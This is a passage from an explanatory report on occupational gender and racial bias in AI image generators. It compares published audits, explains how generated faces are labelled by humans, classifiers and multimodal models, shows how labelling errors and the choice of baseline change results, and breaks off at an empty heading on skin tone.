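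The most likely explanation seems to be the access route, with some kind of rewriting on the website. None of these studies sent the same prompts through both routes in the same week, which would have settled the matter. OpenAI's own evidence doesn't settle it either. The company reported that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but without a starting figure, that could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

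### From DALL-E 3 to thirteen products in 2025

OpenAI openly made prompt rewriting part of DALL-E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that inside ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 turns a vague request into a more detailed prompt before the image generator receives it. A person who types "a nurse" into ChatGPT may therefore be testing both models.

*Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) compares DALL-E 3 with SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, on nine occupations with 100 images each. DALL-E 3 did better on the biases that researchers usually measure, probably because of its safeguards. It did worse on some that they don't usually measure. For example, its nurses had more uniform hairstyles and grooming. Chief executives had grey hair in SDXL's images and dark hair in DALL-E 3's. Correcting for gender and race can evidently leave other parts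 of a stereotype in place.

It was also easy to do better than SDXL. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali, 2026) cites a test that found occupational gender bias in over 74% of DALL-E 3's images.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) is the broadest comparison of more recent products. It covers 75 professions: 25 that people associate with men, 25 with women and 25 with no strong association. A program wrote one prompt for each profession, describing a person at work without giving a gender. Contreras sent every prompt once to each of the 13 models between 7 July and 1 August 2025. The models refused ten requests, which left 965 images.

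A language model then judged whether each image showed a man. A human rater checked 140 of the images and agreed with the model on 96.4% of them. Most disagreements involved unclear pictures, such as those with a hidden face.

Across all the models, men appeared in 93.0% of the images for male-associated jobs, 68.3% for mixed jobs and 22.5% for female-associated jobs. The table gives the results for one model from each company. Each percentage in the table is based on about 25 images, so differences of 10 or even 20 points between models may be due to chance.

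| Company and model | Men in male-associated jobs | Men in mixed jobs | Men in female-associated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT Image 1 | 96% | 88% | 16% |
| Google, Imagen 4 | 96% | 44% | 16% |
| Amazon, Nova Canvas | 64% | 44% | 38% |
| xAI, Grok-2 | 100% | 84% | 24% |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX1.1 [pro] | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| Alibaba, Wan 2.2 Plus | 92% | 88% | 24% |
| Runway, Gen-4 | 96% | 40% | 4% |
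| Recraft, Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% |
| US workers in these jobs | 81% | 50% | 17% |

OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 produced identical results for the stereotyped jobs. For the mixed jobs, GPT Image 1 drew 22 men in 25 images and Imagen 4 drew 11, a difference too large to be due to chance. This suggests that a generator has at least two separate tendencies: it follows a stereotype where one exists, and otherwise uses a default that varies by company.

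An overall average can hide the first of these. Gen-4 had the widest split of any model in the test, drawing men in 96% of the images for male-associated jobs and 4% of those for female-associated jobs. Yet men appeared in 46.7% of all its images, which is close to balanced.

Nova Canvas was the only model without a statistically significant difference between male-associated and female-associated jobs. Contreras takes this as evidence that strong bias is a design choice and not an unavoidable consequence of building powerful models, which seems right. He thinks Amazon most likely used a layer that rewrites prompts or filters images, but an API test can't confirm that. The bias in Amazon's older model, Titan Image Generator v2, also looks fairly moderate, but the model refused nine of the 25 prompts for male-associated jobs. Most of its refusals involved authority figures, so its score leaves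 out some of the most informative cases.

Contreras concludes that the models exaggerate gender stereotypes relative to real workforces. The data support this for male-associated jobs, where men's share of the images was about 12 percentage points higher than their share of U.S. workers. In female-associated jobs, men averaged 22.5% of the images and only 17.0% of the workers, yet the paper reports a shortfall of men of about six points. The minus sign in its table seems to mean a weaker stereotype, which Contreras misreads as fewer men. The difference for female-associated jobs is small enough to be due to chance.

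Men were more common in the images than in the workforce for all three kinds of job, and the gap was largest, at about 18 percentage points, in the mixed jobs. On average, the 2025 models showed both occupational stereotypes and some of DALL-E 2's general lean towards men.

The test has other weaknesses. Contreras works for Aymara, the company whose software wrote the prompts and scored the images, and hasn't published the full set of prompts, to keep developers from training on them. The labour figures are medians of the values that four language models looked up. The audit doesn't measure race. These weaknesses don't cast much doubt on a gap as wide as 93% against 22.5%, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on a model's exact rank.

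### Prompts with no job at all

An auditor can see a generator's default more directly by leaving the job out of the prompt. Balestrio (2026) did this in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana). The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic". Balestrio ran each prompt 400 times on each model, for 3,200 images, and used an automatic classifier to assign gender, race and age.

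The classifier labelled 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images as women, but 70.6% of those in GPT's as men. It classified about 96% of the faces in each set as white, and found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 images and only 44 in GPT's. The people in Gemini's images also looked younger, at 26.5 years on average compared with 31.7 in GPT's.

GPT Image 1.5 was remarkably sensitive to wording. These are the shares of images that the classifier labelled as men:

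| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Most English speakers would treat these four phrases as near synonyms. An auditor who tried only "a human being" would have concluded that OpenAI's model almost never draws women by default, while one who tried only "someone" would have concluded that it draws women more often than men. The 70.6% average also depends on which wordings were used.

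Balestrio measured darker skin in Gemini's people than in GPT's, although the classifier labelled nearly all of both groups white. Balestrio suggests that makeup is part of the reason, because the women in the images often wore blush or other warm tones. The "96% white" figure is the share of faces that the classifier labelled white, and faces with that label can differ in skin colour.

Because these prompts named no jobs, the audit can't show whether either model stereotypes occupations. Its findings fit the 2025 results for mixed jobs, where OpenAI's model drew twice as many men as Google's. The match is at most suggestive, since the earlier test used different models, GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4. Neither audit covers OpenAI's newer ChatGPT Images 2.0.

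### Midjourney

Midjourney wasn't among the 13 models in the 2025 test, so the evidence about it comes from smaller or older studies. *Bias in Generative AI* covers Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. Women made up a smaller share of the images from all three than of the US workforce (46.8%), although the statistical evidence was weaker for DALL-E 2.

Black people made up 12.6% of US workers, and Midjourney came closest to that share, with 9% of its occupational portraits showing Black people, compared with 5% for Stable Diffusion and 2% for DALL-E 2. Midjourney also came closer than a comparison set of Google images, at 5.4%.

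More than half of the people in Stable Diffusion's portraits in that comparison were Asian. This looks odd because Bianchi and colleagues had found that its images of software developers were almost all of white people, and the large 2023 audit put about half of its job images in the white-man group. *Bias in Generative AI* links the result partly to the training data of the particular Stable Diffusion model it used. If that is right, Stable Diffusion models differ greatly in behavior, and the 5% figure for Black people may not apply to the versions in other audits.

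In a 2024 JAMA Surgery paper, Ali and colleagues audited generated pictures of surgeons. Balestrio cites their work as evidence that generated professionals are more often male and white than real ones.

The newest figures for Midjourney come from October 2026. Kamali and colleagues were building a collection of realistic generated images for experiments on human perception. Before balancing the collection by gender, they generated one Midjourney image for each of 67 occupations, using prompts such as "portrait of a doctor" that did not specify a gender. The images showed 55 men, 11 women and one person whose gender was unclear.

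The 11 women were a nurse, a dental hygienist, a hairdresser, an assistant, an interior designer, a teacher, a flight attendant, a newscaster, a model, a florist and a cheerleader. The BLS publishes the share of women for eight of these jobs or their nearest equivalents. Women are the majority in seven of them, from 74% of flight attendants to 95% of dental hygienists, but make up only 41% of newscasters.

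With one picture per job, only the total is informative. If Midjourney drew men and women with equal probability, 55 or more men out of 66 would be extremely unlikely, but an even split isn't a fair expectation for a list that includes firefighters, bikers and astronauts. A generator that always drew each job's majority sex would also produce about 11 women if women dominated about 11 of the jobs. So the result shows that Midjourney follows the stereotype, but not whether it exaggerates the real imbalance.

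Kamali and colleagues then described each job without naming it, asking for "someone who helps people in hospital" instead of "a doctor", for instance. The number of women doubled to 22. Thirteen occupations, including architect, astronaut, biologist and firefighter, switched from a man to a woman and only two switched the other way, an imbalance that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Perhaps job titles carry gender associations that a plain description avoids. Another possible explanation is the word "someone", which begins the example description and changed the people in GPT Image 1.5's images from mostly men to mostly women. The word may not have the same effect in Midjourney, which is a different model, but a rerun with "a person who helps people in hospital" would be an easy way to check.

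## How is a generated face given a gender or a race?

A generated face belongs to no real person, so an audit can count only perceived gender and perceived race, as judged by a viewer or a program, even when the face looks unambiguous. Contreras therefore describes what he measures as "gender presentation", meaning the visual cues that people read as male or female. In the BLS data, by contrast, a nurse's gender and race come from answers that someone gave in a survey.

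A label can still be wrong in the weaker sense that it differs from what most viewers would see, or from the prompt if the prompt asked for a woman. Auditors mean one of these two mismatches when they report an error rate for generated faces.

### Human reviewers

A human reviewer sees the whole image, including the clothes, hair and room, and picks a category. The auditor can also allow "unknown" as an answer.

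For *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers independently sorted pictures of workers from DALL-E and FLUX into male, female and unknown. They agreed very often, which they attributed to the way the pictures showed gender. DALL-E gave women skirts, long hair and high heels, and gave men beards and suits. FLUX drew more varied people, and the researchers disagreed about them more often.

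Reviewers agree so often partly because the pictures follow stereotypes. A woman with cropped hair and overalls gives them fewer cues to her gender, so their labels are probably least reliable for the pictures that break the stereotype.

Race is harder to judge than gender. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, showed 19 volunteers 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six racial categories, and asked for a first impression. The category in the prompt counted as the right answer. The volunteers got 97% of the Black faces right, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the white faces. They did much worse on the other three groups. They labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and they were about as likely to call a Latino face Middle Eastern as Latino.

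Some of this may come from the generators, since two of the eight models produced very similar faces for "Indian" and "Latino". Either way, nobody can count these groups reliably by eye, and Wei and colleagues merged all three into a category called "Others".

### Classifiers trained on photographs

Large audits usually leave the labelling to software. FairFace and DeepFace are two common choices, and both work in roughly the same way:

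1. Find a face in the picture and crop to it.
2. Feed the crop to a neural network that has learned from labelled photographs of real people.
3. Return a score for each category and take the highest.

Both offer only "man" and "woman" as gender labels. They assign one of these even to a figure that a human reviewer would mark as unknown, and they don't count androgynous or non-binary people separately.

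The first step also affects the count, because auditors must choose how to handle pictures in which the program finds no face. Wei and colleagues discarded such pictures and generated new ones. This usually affected few images, but when they asked one model for a "fearful" person, they had to replace 29% of the images. Several of the models often drew frightened people with their hands over their faces. If the men and women in the pictures hide their faces at different rates, discarding those pictures changes the measured share of each gender.

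On photographs of real people, FairFace got gender right 97% of the time and race about 90%. Wei and colleagues also tested it on faces generated from prompts that stated the person's gender, race and age group. Across six emotions, it correctly classified the gender of 97 to 100% of the women and all of the men. It was again less accurate on race, classifying only 70% of the happy white faces and 80% of the disgusted ones as white.

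FairFace also had trouble with the groups that confused the volunteers. For each pair of groups, Wei and colleagues measured the distance between the groups' average positions in FairFace's internal representation, divided by the typical spread within a group. White, Black and Asian faces were 6 to 7 spreads apart. Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces were less than half a spread apart, so the groups almost entirely overlapped.

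Testing a gender classifier on images whose prompts specify a gender probably overstates its accuracy. A prompt for "a woman" tends to produce an unmistakable woman, while a prompt for "a mechanic" may produce someone whose gender is harder to classify. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports a perfect gender score for its own classifier on images from SDXL, but all 20,000 prompts asked for a male or a female person.

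*Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) tested DeepFace under conditions closer to those of an audit, comparing its labels with human labels on generated pictures of people in various jobs. DeepFace's average F1 score for gender was 0.81. F1 combines the share of the program's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Its race labels were worst for Middle Eastern, Latino and Asian faces. It also estimated people to be younger than the human reviewers did, especially men.

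### Distance to an average face

Bianchi and colleagues used no ready-made classifier but compared each picture's CLIP embedding, or vector, with an average for each group. They calculated the averages from portraits in the Chicago Face Dataset, using 75 men and 75 women for gender, and 100 Asian, 100 Black and 100 white people for race. Each generated picture got the label of the nearest average:

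label of image x = the group g with the largest cos(v_x, a_g)

Here v_x is the vector of the generated picture, a_g is the average for group g, and the cosine measures how similar the two are.

Each picture got the label of the nearest average, however poorly it fit, so a face that most viewers would call Latino had to count as Asian, Black or white. The researchers reported only "white" and "non-white", which hides some of these errors but not all.

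The vector also reflects the picture's overall appearance, style and composition, so a uniform, a hairstyle or a hospital corridor could push a picture towards one average or the other. CLIP learned from captioned web images, and if it associates nursing with women, the uniform alone might make a nurse count as slightly more female. Nobody has shown that this error occurs here, but the paper's description of the method includes no error rate that would rule it out.

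Bianchi and colleagues do word their results to fit the method. They write that the model "represents" an image as white or female, since CLIP is itself a component of Stable Diffusion. That is a statement about the system's own associations, and human viewers might see the same pictures differently. (Luccioni and colleagues, who sorted pictures into groups of similar images, avoided naming the groups in advance.)

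### Asking a multimodal model

The newest method is to ask a general-purpose AI model about the picture. Contreras asked a model whether the person was a man, and it returned a yes or no, a confidence score and a written explanation. A "no" covered both women and people the model couldn't classify. When a face was hidden, his human rater was more likely than the model to guess, so the model may have labeled some pictures "not a man" that a person would have counted as men.

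Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, generated 45,000 pictures with three models and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label race. To make the labelling easier, they asked the models for something like an ID photo, with one person looking straight at the camera against a clean background. They instructed Gemini to reply with only one of five labels: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other.

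To see how reliable the labels were, two members of the team labelled a random sample of 300 pictures themselves. The team then calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of pictures on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same mix of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

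The correction matters most when one category dominates. Suppose two reviewers each call 90% of the faces white. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 82% of the pictures (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Mucher and colleagues got a kappa of 0.786 between the two people, and an average of 0.715 between the people and Gemini. Both count as "substantial" agreement by a widely used convention. If chance alone would give 30% agreement, these values correspond to agreement on about 85% and 80% of the pictures.

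The figure for the two people matters more. They were colleagues looking at pictures designed to be easy to label, and they still disagreed about a fair number. Because there is no true answer to check against, a classifier can hardly be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other, and Gemini came fairly close to that limit. Gender seems easier to label. Contreras reports a kappa of 0.92 between his judge and one person.

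The Hispanic category was much less reliable. Agreement among all three labellers was 0.463 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. When they disagreed about whether someone was Hispanic, the alternative label was White in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%. The two people also disagreed with each other a good deal, so replacing Gemini with a person wouldn't have solved the problem.

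Mucher and colleagues point out that Hispanic is an ethnic category based on linguistic origin, and that a Hispanic person can have any appearance. People answering a survey can report that they are Hispanic, but someone labelling a picture can only judge whether the person shown fits an idea of what Hispanic people look like.

Gemini also tended to mislabel people as Hispanic when the human reviewers saw them as white. This error could explain part of one result: the audit found that Google's Imagen 4 Fast, one of the three generators, showed too many Hispanic people in pictures of residents of American places. It can't explain why the same generator showed too many white people in pictures of workers, because it lowers the count of white people.

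### How labelling errors change a count

Labelling errors don't cancel out when a classifier misreads one group more often than the other. Let m be the share of pictures that viewers would see as men. Let s_m be the share of men that the classifier labels correctly and s_f the share of women. The pictures labelled "man" are the men it gets right plus the women it gets wrong:

observed male share = m × s_m + (1 − m) × (1 − s_f)

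Suppose 5% of the pictures for a job show men, and a classifier correctly labels 98% of men but only 70% of women, labelling the other women as men. The correctly labelled men make up 4.9% of all the pictures (0.05 × 0.98), and the mislabelled women make up 28.5% (0.95 × 0.30). The audit would therefore report about 33% men, more than six times the true figure.

The same classifier gives nearly correct figures for jobs dominated by men, such as engineer and firefighter. If 97% of the pictures show men, it labels 96% as men. But in jobs where a generator draws almost only women, a classifier that often mistakes women for men will make the generator look balanced, or even biased towards men.

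Errors of this size do occur. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, tested three classifiers on faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. The prompts named a race (Asian, Black or white) and a gender, and the researchers generated 200 faces for each combination and cropped each picture to the face. These are the shares of faces whose label matched the prompt, for prompts with no other description:

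| Classifier | Women, version 2.1 | Men, version 2.1 | Women, version 3.5 | Men, version 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 51.1% | 99.6% | 76.5% | 100% |
| InsightFace | 80.9% | 87.5% | 83.0% | 89.8% |
| FairFace | 96.8% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

(The paper's breakdown by race doesn't always match these averages. For women in version 2.1 it gives about 62% for InsightFace, though for DeepFace the difference is only about one point.)

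DeepFace classified almost half of the women from version 2.1 as men. FairFace classified nearly all of the same faces as women, so most of the errors must be DeepFace's, not cases where the generator drew a man when asked for a woman. DeepFace did worst with Black women, correctly classifying 32.5% of them as women, compared with 56% of white women and 61% of Asian women.

DeepFace's accuracy also varied widely with the person's expression. It recognised 68.7% of the women described as happy in the prompt and 11.3% of those described as unhappy. The earlier *My Kind of Woman* (Doh and others, 2024) found that DeepFace's error rate was about 86% for Black women in the "unattractive" group, while Amazon's commercial classifier, Rekognition, remained accurate for women and men in both the attractive and unattractive groups.

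DeepFace classifies women more accurately in the newer model's images, so it can also create a false appearance of progress. If both versions drew equal numbers of women and men, the error rates in the table would lead DeepFace to classify 74% of version 2.1's faces as men, but only 62% of version 3.5's. That would look like a 12-point improvement even though the generator's gender balance hadn't changed.

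### Are Stable Diffusion's nurses all women?

Two audits of Stable Diffusion reached incompatible results on the gender of generated nurses. Bianchi and colleagues found that all the nurses in their 100 pictures were female. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Shesh Narayan Gupta and Nik Bear Brown used DeepFace and found that 35% of the nurses were male in version 1.5, 41% in version 2.1, 40% in SDXL and 42% in version 3 Medium. They also had 100 pictures per version, so chance can't explain a gap this wide.

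The difference in versions is a weak explanation on its own. Bianchi and colleagues used version 1.4, and version 1.5 is closely related and has the same design. It would be surprising if the share of men had risen from zero to a third between the two.

The prompts differ more. Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a photo of the face of a nurse". Gupta and Brown used five wordings, including "a headshot of a nurse" and "a professional photograph of a nurse at work". Balestrio's results for "someone" and "a human being" show that wording can have large effects. Bianchi and colleagues reported similar results from other wordings, including one close to one of Gupta and Brown's, but gave no figures.

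A picture of a nurse at work can also include a patient or a doctor, or show a face that is small or turned away. Gupta and Brown report that faces were detected in all their images, but they ran DeepFace with a setting that makes it return a label even when it finds no face, so a label doesn't prove that it found one.

The remaining possibility is that DeepFace mislabelled the faces. If all the nurses generated by version 2.1 were women, DeepFace would report 41% men if it recognised only 59% of them as women. In the test by Doh and colleagues, it recognised 51.1% of women with neutral expressions and 68.7% of women with happy ones, so classifier error alone could account for the entire 41% reported for that version.

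DeepFace's errors would probably explain only part of the difference between version 3 Medium and Bianchi's result. Doh and colleagues tested the later 3.5 Medium and found that DeepFace misclassified 23.5% of the women. If the same rate applied to version 3 Medium, the actual share of men would be about 24% rather than the reported 42%, still far from Bianchi's result. These calculations also assume that DeepFace performs the same on pictures of nurses as on tightly cropped faces, which nobody has tested.

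Gupta and Brown knew that DeepFace had been trained mainly on photographs, so one of them labelled a random sample of 50 pictures from the whole audit. These labels matched DeepFace's in 48 cases, or 96%.

This check suggests that DeepFace missed women less often in the audit than in the version 2.1 test. It had labelled 76.4% of the audit's images male. If it had missed women at the same rate as in that test, about 11 of the 50 labels checked would have been wrong, and finding only two errors would be very unlikely.

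The sample of 50 images provides almost no evidence about how accurately DeepFace labelled nurses, though. Nurses were one of 20 occupations, so the sample would contain two or three of them. DeepFace labelled 158 of the 400 nurses male. Even if all those labels were wrong, they would make up only 2% of the 8,000 Stable Diffusion images, or about one image in the sample.

The check is also too small to give a precise error rate for women in general. It found two errors in 50 (4%), which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. If all the errors were women labelled as men, a 4% rate would mean that DeepFace missed about one in seven of the women in the audit, which would account for less than half of the nurses labelled male. A 14% rate would mean that it missed about 37% of the women, enough to account for most or all of those nurses.

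CLIP might also have made the opposite error, counting some male nurses as female because of their uniforms or surroundings. But to produce a result of 100%, it would have had to misclassify every man in the set.

The best supported of these explanations is that DeepFace misread the faces, because a published test shows errors of about the right size in the right direction. Misreading would also help explain why Gupta and Brown found that 57.6% of the faces were men across ten occupations that women have historically dominated. But the cause is still uncertain, because neither audit labelled the other's pictures, and differences in wording and version could also have contributed.

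Another team could find out at little expense. Gupta and Brown haven't released their pictures, but they used fixed random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting noise) and published their settings and scripts. The team could therefore regenerate the 400 pictures of nurses and have several people label them by eye. Running Bianchi's prompt through the same four versions would then show how much of the remaining difference comes from the wording.

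## What are the images compared with, and when is a skew an amplification?

If 3% of the judges in a generator's images look like women, an auditor knows who appeared but not how far the result departs from reality. That depends on the baseline. Auditors draw on at least four baselines from the real world, and the same images can look badly skewed against one and nearly accurate against another. (Some audits use the model's training images instead, which tests whether the model exaggerates what it learned.)

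### Four baselines

An even split is the simplest baseline because it needs no outside data. For gender, it means 50% women in every job. For race, the even share depends on how many categories the auditor uses. It is about 14% with the seven groups in FairFace and 20% with the five labels that Mucher and colleagues gave Gemini.

Most audits that look for amplification compare their images with the US workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys households every month and publishes yearly averages by occupation. The relevant editions are the 2021 table, *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, which is close in time to the first audits, and the 2025 table, *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

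Worldwide figures are harder to find. Contreras used language models to look them up, and the figures came mainly from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency.

Image search results show what people would have seen before generators existed. Naik and Nushi compared their generated images with both BLS data and Google results from 2020, and concluded that generators were in many ways worse than even search. Search is a lenient baseline, though, because its results have the slight skew that Kay and colleagues measured. A generator that produced 45% women for an evenly split job would fall five percentage points short of the workforce but match search.

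The results from Contreras's 13 models show how much the choice of baseline matters. The last three columns give the share of men in the images minus their share in each baseline, in percentage points.

| Jobs | Men in images | Against an even split | Against US workers | Against workers worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with men | 93.0% | +43.0 | +11.9 | +8.5 |
| Mixed | 68.3% | +18.3 | +18.5 | +15.5 |
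| Associated with women | 22.5% | −27.5 | +5.5 | +2.8 |

In the bottom row, the images of female-associated jobs show a far smaller share of men than an even split, but a slightly larger share than either workforce. The images are therefore heavily stereotyped, but no more so than the labour market.

Workforce amplification is the narrower claim that the images lean the same way as the workforce, but further. The male-associated jobs pass that test against both workforces, and the female-associated jobs pass it against neither. The worldwide figures are rough, however. The language models' estimates for a single profession had an average standard deviation of 5.4 points, so a difference of 2.8 is close to a tie.

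### Three ways to measure the difference

The representation gap compares the images with the workforce:

gap = share in images − share in workforce

For Bloomberg's images of judges, the gap for women is 3% − 34% = −31 percentage points. A negative gap means the images show too few women.

The second measure ignores the workforce:

distance from an even split = |share in images − 50%|

Women make up 3% of the judges in the images, which is 47 points from an even split and close to the maximum of 50. Real judges are 34% women, 16 points from an even split in the same direction, so the images amplify the imbalance.

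The distance doesn't show which group is missing, since a generator that drew women in 97% of its images of judges would also score 47. But it has an advantage when an auditor averages over many jobs, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. With signed gaps, a generator that draws too few female judges and too many female housekeepers can have an average near zero.

A large gap between the images and the workforce can reverse a real imbalance rather than amplify it. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that 31% of the hair stylists in SDXL's images were women, compared with 92% in the workforce. The paper calls this difference of −61 points, almost twice the gap for judges, an "amplification gap". But if DeepFace's labels are right, SDXL showed a mostly female occupation as mostly male, and its images were 19 points from an even split, while the workforce is 42 points from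 one.

Race usually involves more than two groups, and an auditor may want one number for all of them. Mucher and colleagues use total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the share of group x in the images, and Q(x) is its share in the baseline. The formula adds up the differences between these shares, ignoring their signs, and halves the total because each surplus in one group is counted again as a shortfall in others. The result ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no group in common.

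The next table gives an invented example with two generators.

| Group | Workforce | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Black | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Asian | 10% | 10% | 30% |

For generator A, the differences are 20, 10, 10 and 0 points. Half their sum is 20 points, so the total variation distance (TVD) is 0.20, and a fifth of the images would have to change group to match the workforce. For generator B, the differences are 20, 0, 0 and 20 points, so the TVD is also 0.20.

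The scores are equal, but A draws too many white people and B too few. Against an even split of 25% per group, A scores 0.55 while B stays at 0.20. A TVD is therefore useful for ranking generators quickly, but only the separate differences show which groups are underrepresented.

Chance also raises a TVD, because random differences in either direction count as distance. A generator that matched this invented workforce perfectly would still score about 0.06 on average in a test of 100 images.

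### How much of a gap could be chance?

Because each image is a random draw, auditors usually attach a margin of error to the share they measure:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n the number of images. If an auditor repeated the test many times, about 95% of the results would fall within this margin of the true share. At a share of 50%, the margin is about 22 points for 20 images, 10 points for 100 and 6 points for 300. Halving it takes four times as many images.

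The margin is smaller for lopsided results, about two points when 3% of 300 judges are women. But the formula is unreliable at the extremes. For a batch of nurses with no men, it gives a margin of zero, which is plainly too small.

Sampling error makes one of Naik and Nushi's results look a little worse than it is. They found that only eight of 43 jobs (seven for Stable Diffusion) came within five points of BLS data, using 50 images per job. With that few images, a generator that matched the workforce perfectly would land within five points only about half the time for a job with 50% women. It would do better on jobs with a more uneven gender split, so it should pass on at least 22 of the 43. Eight and seven are still far too low when compared with that figure instead of 43.

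*Newer Is Not Fairer* used 100 images for each job and model. At that sample size, 16 of its 80 results were too close to 50% to show which gender was in the majority, and Gupta and Brown treat those as indicative only. They also tried OpenAI's GPT Image 1 on five jobs with 20 images each, which is too few to show much about any single job.

Chance is harder to rule out in the same paper's measure of how much prompt wording matters. For each job, Gupta and Brown calculated the standard deviation of the share of men across five wordings, with 20 images per wording. The average was between 9.6 and 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model version. But if wording had no effect and the true share was 50%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. Chance variation is smaller for jobs where most images show the same gender, so wording probably had some effect, but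 a smaller one than the raw figures suggest.

A badly chosen prompt can also distort an audit's results even when the margins are narrow. Balestrio's margins were five points or less, but GPT Image 1.5's results for near-synonymous prompts differed by more than 70 points.

The baseline has sampling error too, which audits rarely mention. The share of surgeons who are white is 89.4% in the 2021 table and 69.6% in the 2025 table. The profession is unlikely to have changed that much in four years. More likely, the household survey included few surgeons, because there are only 60,000 to 70,000 in the country. The share of women among reporters and journalists, another small group, fell from 55.3% to 41.1%. Among registered nurses, who number more than three million, it barely changed, from 86.7% to 87.3%.

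The tables give no percentages for occupations with fewer than about 50,000 workers. Floral designers had a percentage in 2021, when there were 50,000 of them, but not in 2025, when there were 49,000. For a job that small, a ten-point gap between the images and the table may reflect the table's year more than the generator's behaviour.

### Job titles and official categories

Prompts use everyday words such as "cleaner", but the BLS sorts workers into its own categories, so the auditor has to decide which category each word refers to.

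"Cleaner" is the clearest problem. *Newer Is Not Fairer* notes that the word could mean janitors and building cleaners, about 29% of whom are women by its figures, or maids and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are women. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. Women made up between 8% and 20% of the cleaners in the images, depending on the version. That is 9 to 21 points below the figure for janitors, which would mean the images exaggerate a male majority, but 69 to 81 points below the figure for maids, and by that comparison they turn a job done mostly by women into one done mostly by men.

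The paper points out that the shortfall exists either way. Its baseline may even be too low. According to the official tables, women were 39.7% of janitors in 2021 and 36.2% in 2025. Weighting the two categories by their 2025 employment gives about 55% women, not 46%.

The shortfall appears with either category, so labelling errors are a bigger threat to this result than the choice of category. In the test by Doh and colleagues, DeepFace recognised only about half of the women from Stable Diffusion 2.1. At that rate, a measured 20% could mean a true share of almost 40%, slightly above the official figure for janitors, and the shortfall could disappear for at least that category.

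"Teacher" covers even more occupations. In the 2025 table, women are 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers, 79.2% of elementary and middle school teachers, 56.5% of secondary school teachers and 52.3% of teachers in colleges and universities. A generator that made 75% of its teachers women would be showing too few if the images were set in preschools and too many if they were set in colleges.

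Gupta and Brown compared images of a "scientist" with all life, physical and social scientists, who are 48% women in their data, and found 1% to 18% women in the images. This broad category hides differences between fields. They note that only about 20% of physicists are women, compared with about 75% of psychologists. If the models draw physicists when asked for scientists, the highest figure, 18%, nearly matches the share of women among physicists. The data has no category for "babysitter", so the paper uses childcare workers.

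Even the judge example has this problem. The figure of 34% women comes from the National Association of Women Judges and the Federal Judicial Center, as Nicoletti and Bass explain, not from the BLS. The BLS puts judges in one category with magistrates and other judicial workers, where women were 58.0% in 2021 and 50.5% in 2025. (Gupta and Brown also use 34% and credit it to BLS data for 2023, which is hard to reconcile with either table.)

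With the BLS category as the baseline, the gap for judges grows from −31 points to −55 or −47.5. Women are underrepresented in the images with either baseline, but with this one the images would not amplify a skew in the strict sense, because they would show a male majority where the workforce has a small female one.

### American figures for worldwide products

People all over the world use these generators, but most audits compare the images with American workers. Nicoletti and Bass defend this as "a reasonable measuring stick" because training data come mostly from the internet, where American material dominates. They cite figures from the internet services company Netcraft showing that the United States has more than half of the world's secure internet servers and the most registered websites. English is also the most common language in the captions of Stable Diffusion's training images.

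The defence is only partly convincing. A server in Virginia can hold photographs from anywhere, and people in many countries write captions in English. More importantly, the argument makes American figures a plausible stand-in for the people in the training images, who are a different baseline from the workforce that a user in Lagos or Jakarta knows.

For gender, the choice of country may not matter much on average. Contreras's worldwide figures are within about three and a half points of the American ones for all three kinds of job. But averages over 25 jobs can hide large differences for a particular job in a particular country, so they are unsuitable for judging pictures of Indian construction workers, for example.

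For race, the choice of baseline can reverse the result. A model may show too many Asian people compared with the US population but too few compared with the world population. Mucher and colleagues point out that Asian people would be much more common in a worldwide baseline, and that the mix of faces from one of the models they tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, is closer to such a baseline than to US Census data.

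### Skin tone and race

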